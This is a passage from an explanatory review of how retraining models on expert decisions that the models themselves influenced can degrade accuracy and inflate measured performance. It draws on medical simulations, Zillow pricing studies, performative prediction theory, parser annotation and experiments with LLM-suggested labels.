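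The researchers used the intensive-care records again, along with a dataset for predicting whether people earn more than $50,000 and a small one on credit risk. Their models were neural networks with zero to four hidden layers, where more layers allow a more complicated boundary between the classes. Most experiments used *p* = 1.

Developers commonly choose the threshold that maximises the F1 score, which balances the share of true cases a model finds against the share of its alarms that are correct. On the intensive-care data, this gave an initial false positive rate (FPR) of 0.19. A stricter threshold, with an FPR of 0.09, had a lower F1 score at first but a better average AUC after 2002. For the four-layer network, its F1 score was also higher by the end. Adam and colleagues therefore suggest simulating several updates before deployment and choosing the threshold with the best average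 performance over time. No FPR is safe in every setting, because the damage also depends on how common the condition is. An FPR of 1% corrupts 0.99% of labels if 99% of cases are truly negative, but only 0.01% if 1% are.

Model capacity, the ability to fit complicated patterns, made no clear difference when the initial FPR was 0.1. At 0.2, the network with no hidden layers, a logistic regression, did best at first and deteriorated much less than the deeper networks. The four-layer network deteriorated fastest, although with correct labels it eventually did better than the logistic regression. A developer who chose a network using correctly labeled historical data could therefore easily pick the one most vulnerable to the feedback loop.

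Regularisation techniques discourage a model from fitting every detail of its training data. The researchers tested dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which penalises large weights. Both substantially reduced the deterioration of the four-layer network, and dropout did slightly better. Both also improved the network's initial performance, so a developer gives up little by using them.

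The researchers compared retraining on all data collected so far with retraining on a sliding window that drops older cases as new ones arrive. They retrained the models every 500, 1,000 or 2,500 cases. When they kept all the data, how often they retrained made no significant difference. With the sliding window, frequent retraining was clearly worse once the original data had dropped out.

The 1,000-patient example illustrates why the training window matters. Suppose a developer starts with 5,000 correct labels and adds five batches of 1,000, each with 90 wrong labels. If the developer trains on all the data, 450 of the 10,000 labels are wrong, or 4.5%. Training on only the latest 5,000 cases doubles that share to 9%, even before any growth in the model's errors. The drawback of keeping old data is that if patients or treatments have changed, the old labels may be correct but no longer describe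 the people the hospital treats.

### Why these errors are harder to learn around than random noise

Machine-learning models often learn well from labels that are wrong at random. Suppose random typing errors marked 180 of the 900 healthy patients as ill. In any group of 100 similar healthy patients, about 80 would still be labeled correctly. A model that predicts the majority label would still be right, and more data would make the majority clearer.

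If doctors adopt every false alarm, there are also 180 wrong labels, but they all fall on the fifth of healthy patients whom the old model flagged. Every label in that group is wrong, so collecting more records of the same kind adds more wrong labels that match the earlier ones. A flexible model can fit this pattern closely because a single rule, the old model's, produced it.

Adam and colleagues tested three methods for finding the false labels. One looked for positive labels on cases where the model was least confident, and the other two estimated how much each case helped or hurt the model's performance. On the income data, all three found random errors better than guessing would. The methods were worse at finding the loop's errors, and on the credit data none of them beat guessing. The test used only 200 cases because two of the methods are slow to compute, so the exact rankings are uncertain.

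When people follow only some of a model's advice, retraining does less damage, and the difference is larger than the number of wrong labels would suggest. In one comparison, a model with a false positive rate of 0.2 had half of its false alarms stored as labels, while a model with a rate of 0.1 had all of them stored. Both had about the same number of wrong labels at the first update, but the first model deteriorated much less, probably because some similar cases still had correct labels.

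In that simulation, errors got through at random, but people catch obvious errors far more often than subtle ones, as Beck, Eckman and colleagues found with emissions tables. If doctors behave similarly, they will correct most of the obvious false alarms and accept most of the subtle ones. The labels for subtle cases will then look much like those under full adoption, even if overall adoption is moderate.

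### Limits of the simulations

Both papers are simulations in which a program altered old records according to a rule, so no doctor saw a prediction and no patient received different care. Because the researchers knew every true answer, they could measure the damage exactly. The simulations show that retraining on such labels can make a model worse, but not how often this happens in hospitals.

The 2022 paper mostly assumes full adoption, which the researchers describe as a worst case, and the 2020 paper's lowest constant trust level is 0.5. The median clinician in the study by Levy and colleagues accepted 17% of wrong codes unchanged. At that rate, 31 rather than 90 healthy patients in the 1,000-patient example would be recorded as ill, and the true FPR after one update would be about 23% instead of 28%. The loop would still do harm, but much less, and the harm would take longer to notice.

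In both papers, only false positives change labels. Adam and colleagues say the results would be the same if only false negatives did. An expert who reads scans with a model's help can make both kinds of mistake, and the two can roughly cancel out in the totals. Suppose a better model has an FPR of 2% and misses 20 of the 100 ill patients, and doctors adopt half of its errors of each kind. Nine healthy patients are then recorded as ill and ten ill patients as healthy. The apparent prevalence is 9.9%, close to the true 10%, but a tenth of the ill patients have labels that train the next model to miss similar cases.

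*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a recommendation system in which a positive decision makes a positive outcome 20% more likely and a negative decision makes it 20% less likely. The first model was unbiased, but retraining on the altered outcomes pushed its predictions above people's underlying preferences for one group and below them for another, until the error levelled off. Retraining can therefore bias a model that started out unbiased, at least when decisions change outcomes this strongly.

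### House prices: evidence from a live loop

Zillow, an American property website, publishes the Zestimate, an estimate of each home's market value. Buyers and sellers see it before agreeing on a price, and Zillow uses that price to update its estimates for similar homes. In this loop, the Zestimate is the model's prediction, the sale price is the advised label, and the true answer is what the home would have sold for without the Zestimate.

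Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, built a mathematical model of this market. A seller's valuation in it is

(1 − *α*) × own valuation + *α* × algorithm's price,

where *α* is the seller's reliance on the algorithm. Suppose a home is worth $500,000, the seller knows this, and the algorithm's price is $520,000. If *α* is 0.15 and the home sells at the seller's valuation, the price is $503,000. The algorithm is off by $20,000, but a comparison with the sale price shows an error of only $17,000. If *α* is 0.5, the measured error is $10,000.

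Malik and Manzoor assume that sellers rely more on the algorithm when it reports a smaller margin of error. More reliance in turn makes the measured error smaller, so reliance keeps growing. If nothing interrupts this, sellers end up following the algorithm completely, and sale prices lose all connection to what buyers would otherwise want to pay. A large mistake on a single home still fades, because sellers have other sources of information. The growing danger is misplaced confidence in the algorithm across the whole market. Their model does not predict a price bubble, because the algorithm's temporary errors on different homes are unrelated.

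Data from Zillow support the model's assumptions. Raising a home's Zestimate by $10,000 raised its expected sale price by about $1,500, and a $10,000 higher sale price raised the Zestimates of about 25 similar homes by $2,000 or more. The researchers state that this does not confirm their model's mechanism or findings.

Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, looked for the consequences in actual home sales. They recorded the Zillow pages of about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021. Zillow changed its algorithm three times in 2019, and its price estimates, called Zestimates, moved suddenly although the homes had not changed. The researchers used these moves to separate the Zestimate's effect from other influences on prices. A 1% higher Zestimate raised the listing price by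 0.733%. After listing, a 1% higher Zestimate raised the sale price by 0.081%, with the listing price held constant. Zestimates also changed in response to both prices.

The loop exists, but Fu and colleagues concluded that errors in it fade. They simulated 10,000 comparable homes and raised all of Zillow's Zestimates by 20% on average. Prices jumped, then returned to normal after about 60 simulated weeks. Each step of the loop passed on only part of the error, and averaging over many homes cancelled out errors that affected only some of them. Even if 73% of an error survived each round, only about a fifth would be left after five rounds.

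They then compared areas where sale prices had come out unexpectedly high or low when the COVID-19 emergency began in March 2020. If the loop preserved such disturbances, the gap between the areas should have lasted. For homes listed between May and August, listing prices were about 4% to 5% higher in the "high" areas. From September, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The evidence from Zestimates before listing is less clear. The estimated gap was still 4% for homes listed in November and December, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The study is a working paper that covers three cities and had not been peer-reviewed.

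Both studies find that an error in one home's estimate dies out, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. Fu and colleagues' simulation holds reliance on the estimates fixed at the levels they measured, while in Malik and Manzoor's model it grows as the algorithm appears more accurate. Neither study measured whether sellers came to rely on the Zestimate more over the years, which would be the most direct test of these assumptions.

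Later researchers have sometimes presented this evidence as stronger than it is. Adam and colleagues cite a 2020 version of Malik's paper as a real-world analysis in which the Zestimate amplified price errors. Fu and colleagues describe the same version as a theoretical model. Their description fits the 2023 text better, since that text includes a warning about what the data confirm.

The housing results are encouraging for other loops in which people keep using their own judgement. But sellers learn from buyers' offers whether a price is too high, whereas a radiologist may never learn that a reading was wrong. Averaging also helps less when a model makes the same mistake on every case of a certain kind, because errors in the same direction don't cancel out.

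## Where repeated retraining settles

Errors faded in Fu and colleagues' housing simulation but kept growing in Adam and colleagues' intensive-care simulations. The results differ largely because of how much of each error people correct per round and whether retraining adds new errors. Once retraining on advised labels stops changing the model's performance, the loop has reached a stable point, but performance there may still be poor.

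### An illustration with two adoption rates

The calculation below is a made-up example, not a published result. An expert working alone gets a share *h* of cases wrong, and the current model gets a share *e* wrong. As before, experts adopt the model's correct predictions at a rate *r* and its wrong ones at a rate *w*, and otherwise rely on their own judgement. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that the expert is no more likely to err on the cases the model gets wrong than on any others, and that each new model has the same error rate as the labels it learned from.

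A wrong label can then arise in two ways:

- The model is right, but the expert sets its prediction aside and makes a mistake. This happens in a share (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)*h* of cases.
- The model is wrong, and the expert either adopts the prediction or rejects it and errs anyway. This happens in a share *e*[*w* + (1 − *w*)*h*] of cases.

The sum is the next model's error rate. At a stable point it equals *e*, and solving for *e* gives the long-run error:

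*e** = *h*(1 − *r*) / [*h*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *h*)(1 − *w*)].

The formula is easier to read as odds, the ratio of wrong answers to right ones:

*e** / (1 − *e**) = *h* / (1 − *h*) × (1 − *r*) / (1 − *w*).

The last fraction compares how often experts overrule the model when it is right with how often they overrule it when it is wrong. The loop ends up better than the experts alone if they overrule the model's mistakes more often than its correct answers, and worse if they do the opposite. Here are some results for experts who get 15% of cases wrong on their own and a first model that gets 5% wrong.

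| Correct advice adopted (*r*) | Wrong advice adopted (*w*) | Error after 1, 2 and 3 updates | Long-run error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10%, 12.5%, 13.75% | 15% |
| 90% | 30% | 3.5%, 2.8%, 2.6% | 2.5% |
| 60% | 90% | 10.3%, 14.8%, 18.6% | 41% |
| 100% | 100% | 5%, 5%, 5% | same as at the start |

In the first row, the model starts out three times as accurate as the experts and gradually falls to their level. The same happens at any equal pair of rates below 100%, though the speed differs. After each update, a share *a* of the gap between the model's error and the experts' error remains, so the gap halves with every update at *a* = 0.5 and takes about seven updates to halve at *a* = 0.9. A hospital could lose accuracy this way if it trained its first model on biopsy results and the later ones on its doctors' decisions.

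Experts can behave as in the third row when the right answer looks wrong. In the emissions-table experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues, participants accepted most of the errors that involved definitions, and most participants rejected a correct value that took specialist knowledge to recognise.

Under full adoption, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Every label equals the model's prediction and no expert judgement enters the record, so retraining leaves the error rate unchanged, whether it is 5% or 30%. If an update adds mistakes for some other reason, later retraining doesn't remove them. In Adam and colleagues' simulations, resetting the threshold against contaminated records added false alarms, and the labels preserved them.

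### Random errors and shared errors

When mistakes are random, like the typing errors in the 1,000-patient example, a model can do better than the labels it learned from. Suppose a group of cases look alike and have the same true answer, and the experts randomly mislabel each one with 15% probability. If the model predicts the more common of the two answers in the group, it is wrong only when more than half of the labels are wrong.

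If the current model is right about the group, at most 15% of the new labels are wrong, so the next model is right too. If the current model is wrong, the share of wrong labels is *w* + (1 − *w*) × 15%, which exceeds one half when *w* is above about 41%. At *w* = 30%, 40.5% of the labels are wrong, and one update corrects the mistake. At *w* = 50%, 57.5% are wrong, and the mistake persists through every update. A model that starts with a 5% error rate therefore either corrects its errors in one update or keeps them indefinitely, and it no longer drifts up to the experts' 15%.

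Averaging experts' labels doesn't correct mistakes that most experts make on the same kind of case. If 60% of pathologists misread a rare type of mole, a model that learns the majority label will misread every mole of that type.

The assumption that experts and model err independently also matters, though only when *r* and *w* differ. With *r* = 90% and *w* = 30%, the long-run error was 2.5% under that assumption. If experts working alone would also make nine in ten of the model's mistakes, the long-run error rises to about 9.4%, because they rarely reach the right answer after rejecting a wrong prediction. Retraining makes shared mistakes more likely, since a model trained on experts' decisions learns their habits.

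*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines a related problem, in which people treat the AI's advice as independent evidence although it rests partly on information they already have. It finds that when this overlap is large, a firm should use either the experts alone or the AI alone, never AI-assisted experts. An AI trained on the same experts' past decisions seems to be a clear case of overlap.

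### When the relationship isn't a straight line

In the illustration, the experts behave the same way however good the model is. Sühr and colleagues let their behaviour vary with the model's quality. Their central tool is the collaborative characteristic function, a curve that gives the average performance of people who decide with a model's help at each level of model performance. They measure both the people's and the model's performance against the true answer.

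On a graph with the model's performance on the horizontal axis and the assisted experts' performance on the vertical axis, the two are equal along the 45-degree line. Suppose a firm launches a model that scores 60%, and experts who use it score 70%. The firm trains the next model on their decisions. If it learns them perfectly, it also scores 70%. Experts using the 70% model may reach 76%, and the process repeats until the curve of expert performance meets the 45-degree line. There the experts no longer improve on the model, and the loop is stable.

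Sühr and colleagues prove that if the curve never falls below the line, performance never declines from one update to the next and eventually reaches a stable point. They call this collaborative improvement. Performance must stop rising because it has a ceiling and each step that counts as a change must be at least some minimum size. In collaborative harm, the curve never rises above the line, and performance falls until it reaches a stable point.

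A real curve may cross the line several times. Suppose it crosses at 55%, 70% and 95%, lying below the line between 55% and 70% and above it between 70% and 95%. A first model that scores 68% then sinks towards 55%, and one that scores 72% climbs towards 95%. Two otherwise similar hospitals could end up with very different scores because one launched a slightly better model.

Loss of skill is one mechanism that could produce such a curve. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) models a loop in which using AI erodes skill and low skill encourages more use of AI, which can create two stable states. If people keep practicing enough while they work with AI, only one stable state remains. In *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026) simulated people and language models that learn from each other, and growing reliance on the AI moved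 the system to a poor state with little diversity. Both are simple mathematical models, so they show that a bad stable state is possible but not how likely it is.

A firm cannot tell from its own records which stable point it has reached. At both 55% and 95%, the model matches the recorded decisions and another update changes nothing. Even a loop that is still getting worse appears to be working well, because each new model fits the latest decisions well. To find its position on the curve, the firm needs true answers for at least some cases.

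The theory assumes that each new model reproduces the experts' performance exactly. If a model learns only part of what the experts added, the gain from their corrections shrinks, and repeated retraining can make performance worse instead of better. Sühr and colleagues represent this imperfect learning by tilting the 45-degree line, which moves the stable points.

### The knapsack experiment

To estimate part of such a curve, Sühr and colleagues needed a task with a known best answer, so they used the knapsack problem. A person picks from items that each have a weight and a value, trying to get the greatest total value within a weight limit. With 18 items, a computer can find the best selection, but people find it hard. The researchers scored each selection by its value as a percentage of the best possible value.

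1,408 people in the UK completed ten problems each, with three minutes per problem. The researchers excluded those who had reloaded the page or used the back button and analysed the remaining 1,289. Some participants saw the solution of one of six models, which scored between about 72% and 92% on average.

People without a model scored 90.9%, those with the weakest model scored 89.4%, and those with the strongest scored 92.6%. The difference between the first two scores could be due to chance. People added 17.5 percentage points to the weakest model's score but only 0.5 to the strongest's, and the 0.5-point gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Sühr and colleagues concluded that the curve meets the line, where people score the same as the model advising them, near 92%. On this estimate, a firm could launch the weakest model, train a second version on the decisions people make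 with it, and have that version score about 89%.

The participants could have done better still by submitting whichever was worth more, their own selection or the model's. The screen showed both values, but many didn't do this. The resulting loss grew as the models improved. People followed better models more often, but when they departed from a good model's selection, they were more likely to end up with a worse one. Bonuses for good performance made no clear difference, although the researchers tested different bonus sizes only on people who worked without a model.

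The main limitation is that the researchers never ran the loop. They trained all six models on the best solutions, which a computer had found, not on participants' answers. Training each model on the answers people gave with the previous one would have required a new round of the experiment for each model. The 92% is therefore a projection from six separate groups. Afterwards, the researchers trained models on participants' answers and found that these models' performance spanned a wide range that included the six tested levels. But two models with the same score can make different mistakes, and people may be worse at catching mistakes that resemble their own.

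The best model tested is also at the supposed stable point, so the experiment can't show what happens above it. By a stricter measure, the share of problems solved perfectly, people improved on all six models and no stable point appeared in the tested range. Doctors making a diagnosis also have no running total they can use to check whether their answer is better than the model's. The study provides good evidence that people can improve a weak model in a task where they can check their work, but little evidence of where a diagnostic loop would settle.

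### Performative prediction

The general theory of such loops comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if it changes what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues studied what happens when a developer repeatedly fits a new model to the data that the previous model produced. They proved that the models approach a single stable point if three conditions hold:

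- The loss, which measures the size of the model's errors, is strongly convex. As the model's parameters vary, it forms a bowl with at least a certain curvature, *γ*, so one setting is clearly the best.
- The loss is smooth. Its slope changes by at most *β* times any change in the parameters or the data.
- The data are not too sensitive to the model. A change in the parameters shifts the data by at most *ε* times as much, and *ε* is smaller than *γ*/*β*.

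Each round then reduces the distance to the stable point to at most *εβ*/*γ* of what it was. If any condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. The developer retrains alternately on ones and zeros, and the model flips back and forth forever.

As a simple example of an advised label, suppose a radiologist measures a tumour and records a weighted average of their own estimate and the model's, with weight *a* on the model's. With squared error as the loss, *γ* equals *β* and *ε* equals *a*, so the conditions above imply that retraining converges whenever *a* is below 1, which agrees with the earlier illustration.

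Real experts fit the conditions less well. The theory assumes that a model produces the same data whenever it is shown. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, participants' own first answers shifted over the session, so the same predictions would have led to different labels early and late. People may also react abruptly. If a doctor ignores a risk score of 0.49 and acts on one of 0.51, a tiny change in the model can change many labels. The blog post *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions* (2021) raises a similar doubt about settings where a person oversees the predictions.

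Neural networks also violate the convexity condition. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence for a loss that isn't convex in the parameters, but under a different assumption about how the data depend on the model.

Convergence says nothing about accuracy, and here the theory's own standard of success is a poor guide to advised labels. Perdomo and colleagues call a model optimal if it has the smallest error on the data that it produces itself. A model that experts always copy meets this standard perfectly, even if half of its predictions are wrong. One of their examples shows the difference in numbers. A coin comes up heads with a probability that depends on a feature, which is either +1 or −1, and on the model's own forecast:

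probability of heads = ½ + (*μ* + *εθ*) × feature.

The model predicts ½ + *θ* × feature. When the coin's own bias *μ* and *ε* are both 0.2, retraining from *θ* = 0 gives 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and settles at *μ*/(1 − *ε*) = 0.25. The optimal model, meaning the one with the lowest error on the outcomes it helps produce, has *θ* = *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*), or about 0.33, because a more extreme forecast makes the outcomes easier to predict. If the outcomes are diagnoses that doctors record for patients whose condition has not changed, the model that retraining settles on overstates the feature's effect, and the optimal one overstates it more.

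When the data respond only weakly to the model, the stable and optimal points lie close together, and Perdomo and colleagues give a bound on the distance that grows with *ε*. When the response is stronger, the points can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem whose only stable point is the model with the highest performative risk.

### How much bias fresh labels can contain

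*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) considers a developer who retrains a model on all the data collected so far. Each new batch contains *m* labels from people working without the model and *k* labels from the current model. The paper tracks a bias, such as the share of photos in which the model labels the cook as a woman.

Their result depends on how faithfully a model reproduces the bias of its training data. If the difference is at most *δ*, and it doesn't grow as the dataset does, then the model's bias never moves further from that of the human labels than

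(*m* + *k*)/*m* × *δ*.

A short calculation shows roughly where the factor comes from. Suppose the dataset's bias has settled at *b* above the human level. The model trained on it has a bias of at most *b* + *δ*. In the next batch, a share *k*/(*m* + *k*) of the labels carries this bias and the rest carries none, so the batch's average bias is *k*(*b* + *δ*)/(*m* + *k*). For the dataset's bias to stay at *b*, this average must equal *b*, which gives *b* = *kδ*/*m*. Adding the model's own *δ* gives the bound. The factor is 5 if one label in five comes from a person, and 2 if half do.

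Whether *δ* is small depends on how the model handles uncertain cases. Taori and Hashimoto describe photos of female health workers who could be doctors or nurses, with two nurses for every doctor in the data. A model that always gives the most likely answer calls all of them nurses. If it instead answers "nurse" for a random two thirds of the photos, it keeps the original balance but gets many individuals wrong. Predicting the majority does remove mistakes when the minority labels are random errors, but a developer can't tell from the labels alone whether a minority label is an error or correct.

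They tested the bound in three settings. The first was an artificial dataset in which half of the images showed dogs. After 90 rounds with 80% model-made labels, the share of images that the model labeled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points, and its accuracy had improved because it had more data. The second used photos of activities in which about 70% of the people were labeled female. The first model already labeled 90% as female. After 16 rounds, that share was 97% with 80% model-made labels and 95% with half. The bound was useless here, since multiplying a *δ* of about 20 points by 2 or 5 and adding the result to 70% gives more than 100%.

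The third setting was text completion with the small language model GPT-2. When the model searched for the most likely text, it used more and more quotation marks, and the increase exceeded the bound. According to the researchers, this happened because this method is not guaranteed to keep *δ* small. When the model sampled text at random from its predictions, the bias grew little.

The *m* human labels in each round have to come from the same source as the original ones, which means people whom the model has not influenced. If experts adopt the model's prediction in a share *a* of these cases, only (1 − *a*)*m* labels are really independent, and the factor becomes

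(*m* + *k*) / [(1 − *a*)*m*].

Even if experts record every label, so that *k* = 0, the factor is 1/(1 − *a*), which is 2 at 50% adoption and 10 at 90%. At 90% adoption, a model that adds one point of bias each time it is retrained could end up ten points away from the experts' unaided judgement. This extension assumes that adoption happens at random, so the factor will be higher for subtle cases, where experts accept more of the errors. The bound is also on the distance from what experts would have recorded alone, so it doesn't cover mistakes they would have made anyway.

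### Stable signals

Perdomo and colleagues need the model's influence to be small, and at high adoption rates it isn't. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, a paper from July, replaces that requirement with another. He assumes that the average outcome for a case is

*α* × *f** + *β* × the model's prediction.

Here *f** is the stable signal, the part of the outcome that the model doesn't affect, and *β* is the strength of the model's influence (not the smoothness constant above). On a video site, *f** could be a video's quality, and the second term reflects people's tendency to watch what the site displays prominently.

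If a developer retrains with squared error and unlimited data, the next model's predictions equal this expression. The influence of the first model therefore shrinks by a factor of *β* with each update if *β* is below 1, and predictions grow without limit if it is above 1. Hardt prevents the growth with a penalty on large predictions, of strength *c*. Retraining then converges whenever *β*, if positive, is smaller than 1 + *c*, and it converges to

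*α* / (1 + *c* − *β*) × *f**.

Repeated retraining settles on a scaled copy of the stable signal, so the model ranks cases correctly but gets the size of its predictions wrong. For example, a site where clicks depend 90% on its own ranking and 10% on quality would still end up ranking by quality.

For advised labels with a constant adoption rate, *α* = 1 − *a* and *β* = *a*, and the stable signal is the expert's unaided judgement. Without a penalty, the model settles on exactly that judgement whenever *a* is below 1, as in the first row of the table. The penalty is unnecessary here. With *a* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.1, it speeds up convergence but shrinks all predictions to half their proper size, so an alarm threshold chosen on the old scale would catch fewer patients.

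Hardt also shows that three consecutive versions of the model are enough to work out both the strength of the influence and the stable signal. Suppose three consecutive versions estimate the risk for a group of similar patients at 40%, 50% and 55%. The change halved from 10 points to 5, so *a* is 0.5. Further changes of 2.5 points, 1.25 and so on would bring the estimate to 60%, which is the share of these patients in whom unaided experts would have recorded the disease. A developer could do this without new labels, but only if nothing except the model changed between versions. If doctors trusted the second version more than the first, or the mix of patients shifted, the calculation would give the wrong answer. Even a correct calculation only recovers what experts would have said, which may be wrong.

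A small stable signal is enough to meet Hardt's condition. Suppose doctors adopt 80% of predictions and half of their remaining judgement reflects habits they picked up from the model. The model's total influence is then 0.9 instead of 0.8, and the loop still moves towards the doctors' original judgement. But it closes only about 65% of the gap in ten updates, compared with 89% without the inherited habits. If advice determines every label, no stable signal is left. Hardt proves that a language model trained only on its own output doesn't change at all, assuming unlimited data, which matches the last row of the table.

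Whether a developer keeps old data also affects how fast retraining settles. Hardt compares training on only the latest mixture of fresh and model-made data with training on a pool that keeps everything. If 10% of new data are fresh, training on the latest mixture halves the first model's error in about seven updates. Training on the full pool, starting with a dataset the size of one batch, takes about 1,000 updates to do the same. Keeping old data helped in Adam and colleagues' simulations because the original labels were correct. If the original labels are contaminated, keeping them preserves the contamination.

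## Why a model looks more accurate when judged by advised decisions

A model tested on advised labels can score higher without getting any better at finding the true answer. The size of the increase depends on the adoption rate.

### One model at three adoption rates

This calculation uses invented numbers. A model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and an expert working alone is right 85% of the time. Their errors are again independent.

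Suppose first that the expert never sees the predictions. The two give the same answer when both are right and when both are wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. They therefore agree on

0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 71%

of cases. Now suppose that the expert adopts the prediction in a random share *a* of cases and decides alone in the rest. The model matches every label in the adopted cases and 71% of the others, so its measured accuracy is

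*a* + (1 − *a*) × 71%.

Judged by the expert's decisions, the model appears 85.5% accurate when the expert adopts half of its predictions and 97.1% accurate when the expert adopts 90% of them. Its true accuracy is 80% in both cases.

Measured accuracy equals true accuracy, plus the share of cases where the model and the label are both wrong, minus the share where only the label is wrong.

| Adoption rate | Both wrong | Only the label wrong | Measured accuracy |
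|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 12% | 71% |
| 50% | 11.5% | 6% | 85.5% |
| 90% | 18.3% | 1.2% | 97.1% |

Labels from the unaided expert understate this model's accuracy, because the expert's mistakes count against it. When the expert adopts the model's advice, most of those mistakes are replaced by the model's own, which count in its favour. At an adoption rate of about 31%, the two effects cancel and the measured accuracy happens to be correct.

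A hospital that tracks this figure every month would see it change for reasons unrelated to the model. If doctors get used to the model and their adoption rate climbs from 50% to 90%, the figure rises by almost 12 points. If they discover some of its mistakes and start to overrule it, the figure falls.

Agreement between experts also rises, and developers often treat it as a sign of good labels. Two experts who work alone and err independently agree on 74.5% of these cases. If both see the same predictions and each adopts 90% of them, they agree on about 94.5%, even though each expert's label accuracy falls from 85% to 80.5%.

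### A better model can lose to the incumbent

Suppose the developer builds a new model that is right 90% of the time and makes errors independent of the expert's and the incumbent's. It agrees with the expert's own judgement on 78% of cases and with the incumbent's predictions on 74%. At 50% adoption, half of the labels come from each source, so the new model matches 76% of them. The incumbent matches 85.5%, so a developer who trusts the test keeps the incumbent even though it is less accurate.

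| Adoption rate | Incumbent (truly 80%) | New model (truly 90%) | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71% | 78% | 85% |
| 50% | 85.5% | 76% | 82.5% |
| 90% | 97.1% | 74.4% | 80.5% |

In this example, the incumbent scores higher than the new model once adoption passes about 21%, and higher than even a model that is always right once adoption passes about 41%.

The new model would score higher if it resembled the incumbent. If it is still right 90% of the time, but all of its errors fall on cases that the incumbent also gets wrong, it matches 84% of the labels at 50% adoption. That is eight percentage points more than an equally accurate model with independent errors. A developer who uses such a test to choose between candidates will tend to choose the one most like the model already in use.

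Something similar seems to happen in machine translation, where translators often correct a program's draft. *StalePO* (2026) compares corrected English-to-Hindi translations with the old program's drafts and with a newer model's output. The corrected text was closer to the old draft in 55.3% of segments and closer to the newer model's version in 23.7%. This alone doesn't prove that the draft swayed the translators, since they would also leave a good draft mostly unchanged. But when the researchers scored models by their similarity to the corrected text, training methods that they describe as producing better translations got worse scores.

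### Two parsers, each ahead on its own labels

In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) directly measured the advantage a model gets when it is judged by decisions it advised. They used parsers, programs that link each word in a sentence to the word it depends on and name its grammatical role, such as subject or object. Linguists often build test sets for parsers by correcting a parser's output, because this is faster than annotating sentences from scratch.

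The researchers took 360 sentences from essays by learners of English and produced three sets of labels. For the first set, one person annotated each sentence from scratch and another corrected the result. For the other two, a person corrected the output of a parser, either Turbo or RBG. For each sentence, the researchers randomly assigned these tasks among five MIT students with months of practice at this work. Nobody who corrected an annotation knew whether it came from a person or a program.

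The scores below are the share of words for which the parser named both the right link and the right role.

| Labels used as the reference standard | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated by a person, then corrected | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output, then corrected | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output, then corrected | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers scored equally well against labels that people had made from scratch. On labels corrected from its own output, each parser beat the other by three to four points. A researcher who had only one of the corrected sets would have concluded that the parser used to create it was clearly better.

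Each parser also scored higher against the other's corrected output than against the human labels. The two parsers learned from the same collection of sentences and shared some tendencies, so labels biased towards one are also slightly biased towards the other.

### Suggestions from language models

Large language models have made this kind of labelling much more common, because they can suggest labels for almost any text without special training. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested what happens when people review such suggestions. In their preregistered experiment, 410 people recruited online produced more than 7,000 annotations. The texts were excerpts from recorded conversations, 200 from New York about COVID-19 vaccines and community support, and 200 from Boston before the city's 2021 mayoral election. Participants marked which themes from a fixed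 list appeared in each excerpt. The New York list had 20 themes, including "Family & Friends" as an influence on health decisions and "Mistrust or Skepticism" about vaccines.

Each participant worked under one of four conditions:

- no suggestions;
- GPT-4's suggested themes, listed as text below the excerpt;
- the same list, with a note that the suggestions came from AI;
- GPT-4's suggestions already highlighted on the answer form.

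The researchers repeated the second condition with another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, and with the Boston conversations. Five people labelled each excerpt in each condition, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

Without suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had assigned. With GPT-4's suggestions, they chose between 81% and 87%, depending on the format, so neither the note about AI nor the majority vote prevented the shift. With Llama's suggestions, the figure was 65%. The share of GPT-4's themes that all five people chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%, which is the rise in agreement between annotators that the calculation above predicts. Participants with suggestions were no faster and failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the others, so carelessness is not an obvious explanation.

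Annotators working alone used the label "basing decisions on data" 4 times, the fewest of three personal motives for vaccine decisions. With GPT-4's suggestions, the count rose to 19, the same as for wanting to get back to normal. From the advised labels, a social scientist would conclude that data had mattered much more to people in these conversations than from the unadvised ones.

To measure the effect on the models' scores, Schroeder and colleagues used F1, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of the model's labels that also appear in the reference standard, and recall is the share of the reference standard's labels that the model also assigned. F1 is

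2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and it is high only when both shares are high. Suppose a model assigns a theme to 20 excerpts, people working alone assign it to 10, and 6 are the same. Precision is 30%, recall is 60%, and F1 is 0.40. If reviewers then accept 8 more of the model's suggestions, the reference standard has 18 excerpts, 14 of them shared with the model. Precision rises to 70%, recall to 78%, and F1 to 0.74, though the model's 20 answers are the same as before.

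On the New York excerpts, GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 against the labels people made alone and 0.79 against the labels people made with its suggestions. Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The largest gain for any theme was in GPT-4's score for "Health Education & Support" by community organisations, which rose from 0.20 to 0.76. GPT-4's score for discussion of life after the pandemic was already 0.81 against the unaided labels and did not change.

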